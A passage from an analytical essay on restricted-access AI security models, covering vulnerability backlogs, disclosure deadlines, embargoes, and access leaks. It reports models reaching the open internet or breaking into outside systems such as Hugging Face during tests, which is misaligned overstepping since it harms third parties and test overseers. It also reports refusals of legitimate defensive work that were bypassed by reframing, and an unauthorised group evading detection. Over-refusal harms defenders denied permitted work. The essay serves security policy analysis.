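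Anthropic's figures imply that it has a large store of unpatched findings. Its reviewers have confirmed about 4,100 more findings than it has passed on after review, although some may be duplicates. Maintainers have received another 4,458 reports for which no patch is known. OpenAI's store is smaller but more dangerous per flaw. When its analysis ended, OpenAI had working exploits for up to 887 kernel flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed in the main version of Linux.

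A backlog lengthens F in the earlier inequality. If a report waits six months in a maintainer's inbox, even a slow attacker who obtains it has time to write an exploit.

The backlog and Mosk's finding that repairs did not slow down concern different organisations, so they do not necessarily conflict. Mosk studied large companies and Linux distributions, and only flaws that someone had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic's reports went to 680 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Even the Glasswing firms may have a hidden backlog, since Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

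Keeping a finding secret does not protect users if someone else finds the same flaw. During the ten days of OpenAI's analysis, other people had fixed, were fixing or were publicly discussing up to 403 of the 948 kernel flaws, or about 43%. They were probably defenders, since they worked in the open. Attackers with similar tools would find some of the same flaws without disclosing them. OpenAI expects this problem to grow, and advises assuming that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an out-of-date system effectively has full control of it.

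Rediscovery also weakens the case for not scanning at all, since a flaw that others are likely to find is already dangerous. But once maintainers have more reports than they can handle, finding another flaw only adds to the backlog, unless it is worse than those already waiting and gets fixed first. Better ranking, ready-made patches and extra maintainers would then probably help more than further scanning.

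The Linux kernel shows that a well-staffed project can recover. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel*, AI-generated reports made the kernel's security mailing list "unmanageable" earlier in 2026. The kernel now fixes around 2,000 CVEs per release. On 8 November, Linux creator Linus Torvalds wrote that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which he said "sounds lovely if true". Few other open-source projects have as many expert contributors or as many companies paying them.

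A bounded channel could create the same backlog inside a customer's company, because a scanning service delivers its findings as soon as they are ready. A customer who exports a thousand of them to a project tracker gives everyone with access to it a list of the company's weaknesses.

### Deadlines, hashes and embargoes

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately and commonly gives the vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing the details. The deadline exists because some vendors would otherwise never fix the flaw. It suits a company that receives a few reports a month. But if a volunteer project receives 50 at once and can fix only ten in time, publishing the other 40 would help attackers without getting any more flaws fixed. Extending the deadline avoids this, but it gives attackers more time to find the flaws independently and exploit them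 before they are fixed.

China's disclosure rules reduce the number of unfixed flaws that are public, but they also give the government a private list of unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to its own hackers or to anyone who stole it.

Developers can also avoid sending maintainers more findings than they can use. OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative pairs engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits with more than 30 open-source projects. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes the aim as finding flaws before the expected "firehose" of AI bug reports arrives, and working with maintainers to patch them. This reduces the backlog directly, but it needs skilled people, who are scarcer than API credits.

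Hash commitments make the backlog easier to audit without revealing what is in it. Anthropic's public ledger has 7,349 entries, each with a hash of one finding's details. At first, an entry shows only the hash and a date. After Anthropic reports the flaw, it adds the status, the discovery date and the severity ratings. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the ledger, so the company can't delete a finding that turned out to be wrong without a trace.

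The hashes can't prove when the company found a flaw, because the dates come from the company's own records and may be earlier than the day it computed the hash. They also can't prove that a finding is correct. Hashing doesn't make the stored report safer either, since someone who steals the original text doesn't need to reverse the hash.

Shared embargo schemes, such as Akrites and Athena, are meant to get fixes ready before a flaw becomes public. A limited group learns of the flaw early and agrees to keep it secret until a set date. This is especially useful for open-source libraries, because thousands of products may contain the same one. If only the library's maintainer knew early, every company using the library would start work on the day attackers learned of the flaw.

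One objection to such schemes is that paying customers get fixes first. The flaw is equally dangerous to a small hospital that can't afford membership, and the early fixes may increase its risk, because attackers could learn about the flaw from a leaked fix. But opening the embargo to everyone would defeat its purpose, and each additional member is another possible source of leaks. It would be fairer to choose members by how many users their updates reach and to release the fix to everyone on the same day.

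According to Tom's Hardware, the Linux team is dropping drivers for old hardware instead of repairing them, because the drivers attract many security reports and hardly anyone uses them. This eliminates all the flaws in those drivers, including those nobody has found. But anyone who still depends on the hardware has to replace it or stay on an old kernel that contains the same flaws.

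## Incidents and practitioners' accounts

Vetted access to a model has the same weakness as an embargo, which works only while everyone inside it keeps the secret. Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would give Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and a group of outsiders was using the model that same day.

### Where the boundary has failed

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access two weeks later, based on an unnamed source and documents. The outsiders were a handful of people in a private Discord channel who collected information about unreleased AI models. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). This is good evidence that they had access to the model, but the details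 of how they got in seem to come mostly from the group's side.

One member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic's. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group also guessed the model's web address, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Accounts differ on whether the contractor's access or the guess mattered more. The Next Web emphasises the guess, while The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the contractor's login details. The group probably needed both, since an address alone shouldn't give access to a restricted model.

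Nobody has reported an attack by the group. The Decoder reported that they used the model for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, they chose such tasks to avoid Anthropic's notice. If that is right, the absence of reported attacks reflects the group's choice and is not evidence that Anthropic would have stopped one. They were still using the model when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond one vendor's environment, but it does not seem to have published the outcome.

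David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen". He thought that thousands of people at the 40 or so companies with access could probably use the model. A leak becomes more likely as the number of users grows. If, hypothetically, each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an outsider in, through carelessness or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 10% with 100 people and about 86% with 2,000. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the Discord group got in.

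His reasoning supports bounded channels. A new Claude Security customer doesn't increase the number of people who can prompt Mythos, and a thief who takes over the customer's account can get scans and findings but can't prompt the model freely. But the leak reportedly came through a contractor working for Anthropic, not through a Project Glasswing company. Anthropic would have had contractors even if it had offered the model to nobody, so a bounded channel might not have prevented this leak.

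Some of the developer's staff always have direct access to the model behind a channel, and with partner products, so do some of the partner's engineers. A partner's software also has to use a credential to send tasks to a server. If that server accepts any prompt, someone who steals the credential can bypass the product's interface. The developer can reduce this risk by having its own server reject everything except the approved task, and by keeping filters on the model, as Anthropic does for constrained products.

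The boundary can also fail without an intruder. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI disclosed cases in which models broke into or acted on outside systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames lapses in operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to get out, so these figures don't give a failure rate. A bounded output channel doesn't prevent such behaviour. If a scanner attacked another company's server to confirm a flaw, the customer might still receive an ordinary finding.

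### Proof, reach and follow-up questions

Many defenders want more than a description of a flaw. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), by Grant Bourzikas, describes the results of testing Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the company's own repositories. Bourzikas writes that models asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and will hedge them with words such as "potentially". The hedged findings vastly outnumber the solid ones, and a person has to spend time dismissing each hedged one.

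Mythos Preview could settle many of these doubts itself by writing code to trigger the suspected flaw, then compiling and running it. If nothing happened, it studied the failure and tried again. Bourzikas calls a suspected flaw without a working proof "speculation", but his team could act on one that came with a proof of concept. Other leading models found many of the same bugs and described them well, but usually stopped before determining whether an attacker could exploit them.

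Suppose a scan produces 500 suspected flaws, 100 of them real, and an engineer needs two hours to check each. The checking takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work. If the 100 real ones came with inputs that crash the program, the engineer could confirm them all in a day or two and start on the repairs. (These numbers are also invented, and some real flaws would be hard to prove.)

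A channel can provide this benefit by sending the customer the input itself, such as the picture with the oversized caption, or by running the test internally and reporting only that the program crashed. The second option reveals less, but the customer has to trust the result and has no ready-made test for the repair. Sending the input makes a strict ownership check more important.

Bourzikas considers it even more important to ask whether an outsider can reach the flaw at all. When Cloudflare's system confirmed a flaw in a shared library, it sent one agent to each repository that used the library to check whether outside data could reach the faulty code. The caption overflow is much less dangerous in photo software that opens only pictures its own company made than in a website that accepts uploads. Cloudflare could check this because its system could search across the company's repositories.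 Claude Security, which takes up to eight repositories, might not have access to the one through which an attacker would get in.

Cloudflare's experience is weaker evidence that defenders need to talk to the model. The company found a general coding agent useful when a researcher already had a lead, but poor at covering a large codebase. One session on a repository of 100,000 lines might usefully cover 0.1% of the places an attacker could target. So Cloudflare built a pipeline in which about fifty agents search at once, each looking for one type of attack in one area. Another agent, which can't report flaws of its own, tries to disprove each finding, and a final agent writes the report to a fixed schema.

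That is close to the design of a bounded output channel. The main difference is that Cloudflare controls every stage and could rebuild the system when the results were poor. A Claude Security customer can edit the threat model and add documents, but can't change how the search works. This limit matters most to companies with skilled security teams, because a company without one would struggle to build such a pipeline even with unlimited access to Mythos.

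Conversation is still useful after the scan. An engineer who doubts that anyone can reach the caption code may want to ask whether Mythos's analysis covered a particular check elsewhere in the program. Claude Security's chat runs on a model the customer already has, so a model weaker than Mythos answers these questions. It can reread the code and the finding, but it may get subtle cases wrong, and those are where an engineer is most likely to need help. A channel could instead offer a short list of fixed follow-ups, such as "check this claim again" or "look for the same mistake elsewhere". Mythos could then run them without accepting an open prompt, though each follow-up would give an attacker another chance to learn something.

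Anthropic gave Cloudflare direct access to the model without the extra safeguards on its public models, but the model still sometimes refused legitimate work. Once, it declined to look for flaws in a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. Another time, it confirmed several serious memory bugs but wouldn't write a demonstration exploit until someone framed the request differently. Bourzikas concludes that such refusals are too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary. The operator of a channel therefore can't depend on them to stop a customer who steers the model. A refusal during a scan could also go unnoticed, because the customer would see only that a proof, or a whole finding, was missing.

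Patches also need testing. When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else. Bourzikas has spoken to security teams that now aim to install a fix within two hours of a flaw's publication. If it takes a day to test that an update hasn't broken anything, they can meet the two-hour goal only by skipping the tests. In the earlier inequality, testing sets a lower limit on F, the time until the target installs the fix, however quickly the model writes a patch.

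All this comes from one company with an unusually strong security team. Bourzikas also recommends defences that sit in front of an application and stop attackers from reaching the flaw, which he acknowledges Cloudflare's products do. The observations about proof and reach are more convincing than this recommendation because they describe work on Cloudflare's own code and include the model's failures.

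### Defenders under attack and independent researchers

Findings are much less useful once an attack has begun. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Hugging Face said the guardrails on American models got in the way of its defence, so it used a Chinese model instead (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

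A code scanner would not have solved this problem. Someone responding to a break-in might ask what a strange script does, then which account ran it, then what else that account touched. Each question depends on the last answer, so nobody can define the artifact in advance. A managed service suits this work better because the partner's staff can ask the questions, but the victim probably needs a contract before the attack. Defense Access also covers incident response, but individuals wait about two days for approval, which is a long time during an attack.

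Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, wrote that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones, according to teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. His company benefits from the spread of open models, but its difficulty during the attack was real. Developers are cautious, the same report says, because attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches deceived models by presenting their work as legitimate defense. A filter that lets through everyone who claims to be under attack would also let those attackers through.

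ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that lists of approved organisations can't anticipate who will be attacked next. This is a good objection to vetted access, and bounded channels partly answer it. Any company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have its code scanned without persuading Anthropic that it is an important target. However, the scan only helps if the company runs it before an attack and fixes the flaws it finds.

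Security teams also complain about refusals in everyday work. In *The safety penalty*, Cisco's threat research group Talos uses the title phrase for the burden on defenders when guardrails meant for the general public block legitimate tasks. Talos considers running a frontier-class model in-house unrealistic for most teams, so they depend on a few providers and their filters. A bounded channel avoids some of these refusals because the developer can adjust the filters to one known task.

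The Hugging Face case and Cloudflare's account show that refusals can obstruct real defensive work, but not how often they do. Talos advises organisations to record how often models refuse their requests. Such records would be more informative than the existing complaints, since people whose requests go through have little reason to write about it. If a random sample of organisations published how many legitimate requests they made and what share models refused, outsiders could estimate how common these refusals are.

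Independent researchers complain that vetting programmes and guardrails now hinder people who attack systems to find flaws, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, a short account of a TechCrunch report from July. Attackers, however, can run open-weight models without anyone's approval. An assessment in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found that these models were speeding up expert users' offensive work but could not yet run a fully automated campaign for someone who simply asked for one. The assessment predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so it may understate what attackers can do now.

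Restricting a better model denies researchers the lead it would give them over criminals, but doesn't by itself leave them behind, because both groups can download the same open-weight models. Researchers do fall behind if their employers forbid Chinese models, or if criminals get past the filters on restricted models while researchers obey the rules. Claude Security's ownership rule excludes most of researchers' work, but they have been able to apply for Defense Access since October, so some of the complaints from July may be out of date.

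### Who gets defended

Axios observed in June that companies used to compete in cybersecurity mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also noted that selective access benefits developers commercially, because they can charge for a dangerous capability while keeping it from most people. This gives them a reason besides safety to restrict access, though it doesn't show that the safety reason is false.

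Anthropic, a private company, had decided which defenders would get Mythos first, and the April leak made its selection look worse. People it had never approved got the model before CISA, the US government agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, a contrast Tech Brew draws in *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026).

Governments can also take access away. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled Mythos and Fable 5 after the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The outlet, citing Fortune, traces the order to concerns raised by Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, which was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. Its account of who lost access is inconsistent, because it describes a shock to every Glasswing company but also says that selected American partners kept the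 preview version.

Channel customers are just as exposed to such an order, because the model runs on someone else's servers, though they would keep the findings and patches they had already received. An open-weight model on a company's own computers would keep working, which is one reason Talos and Delangue want defenders to depend less on a few American providers.

A bounded channel lets more people benefit from a restricted model, but the developer and its partners keep control. The developer still decides which partners to approve and which tasks the model may do, and the partners decide which customers to serve and what to charge. A security company outside the programme may lose business to an approved competitor even if its staff are better.

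OpenAI and its partners reply that most organisations could not use such a model themselves. OpenAI said in August that their customers can benefit "without having to build and run their own specialized cyber AI programs". Milan Patel, who runs Sophos's outsourced monitoring and response business, told Help Net Security that the arrangement brings frontier-grade defence to organisations "unable to deploy these models on their own". A small hospital with two IT staff has little use for direct access to a model, and probably not much more for a list of 300 findings. It needs someone to decide which few matter, test the fixes and install them without shutting down the wards.

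OpenAI agrees with its critics that findings alone are not enough. In the same announcement, it wrote that "A vulnerability report does not protect an organization", and that protection comes from working out which systems are at risk and getting a fix into production. OpenAI and its critics disagree mainly about who should do that work, and OpenAI looks to its partners. But the executives it quotes work for companies that sell these services, and some of the plans were at an early stage. Cisco's DJ Sampath said his company was "exploring" how to integrate the models. These statements don't show how many customers have fixed flaws as a result.

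Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, support part of the partner model but doubt the rest. They compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people more time but doesn't cure anyone. Managed security companies, cloud providers and content delivery networks already serve many customers, so improving their tools is a quick way to reach many organisations. Both helped develop the idea of differential access, and neither is presenting a vendor's product.

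But they don't expect the market to reach everyone. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities often run old systems and can't match the salaries that banks pay security staff. Many have survived because human attackers were scarce and had better targets. That protection is disappearing as AI makes attacks cheaper, but security companies still have little incentive to build products for a small, fragmented group of customers.

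Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to choose which defenders need help first, pay for tools that fit their systems, and send engineers to install them. They cite UPGRADE, a US government programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is building digital copies of these systems so that a failed patch does not harm patients. A bounded channel could supply the findings for such a programme, but most of the money would go to testing and installation.

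They also warn that restricted access makes developers' claims harder to check. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. AISI's tests have since given independent evidence of the model's skill. But claims are harder to check with a channel than with vetted access, because a customer can check whether a finding is correct but can't test how dangerous the model would be without the interface, and so can't judge whether the restriction is justified.

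Restriction may give defenders only a little time. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models lag the leading ones by about eight months, which would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview in December 2026. The gap could be longer for the difficult late steps of an exploit, where open-weight models have done worst. But a utility that takes a year to buy, approve and connect a scanner could still receive its first findings after attackers have a comparable model.
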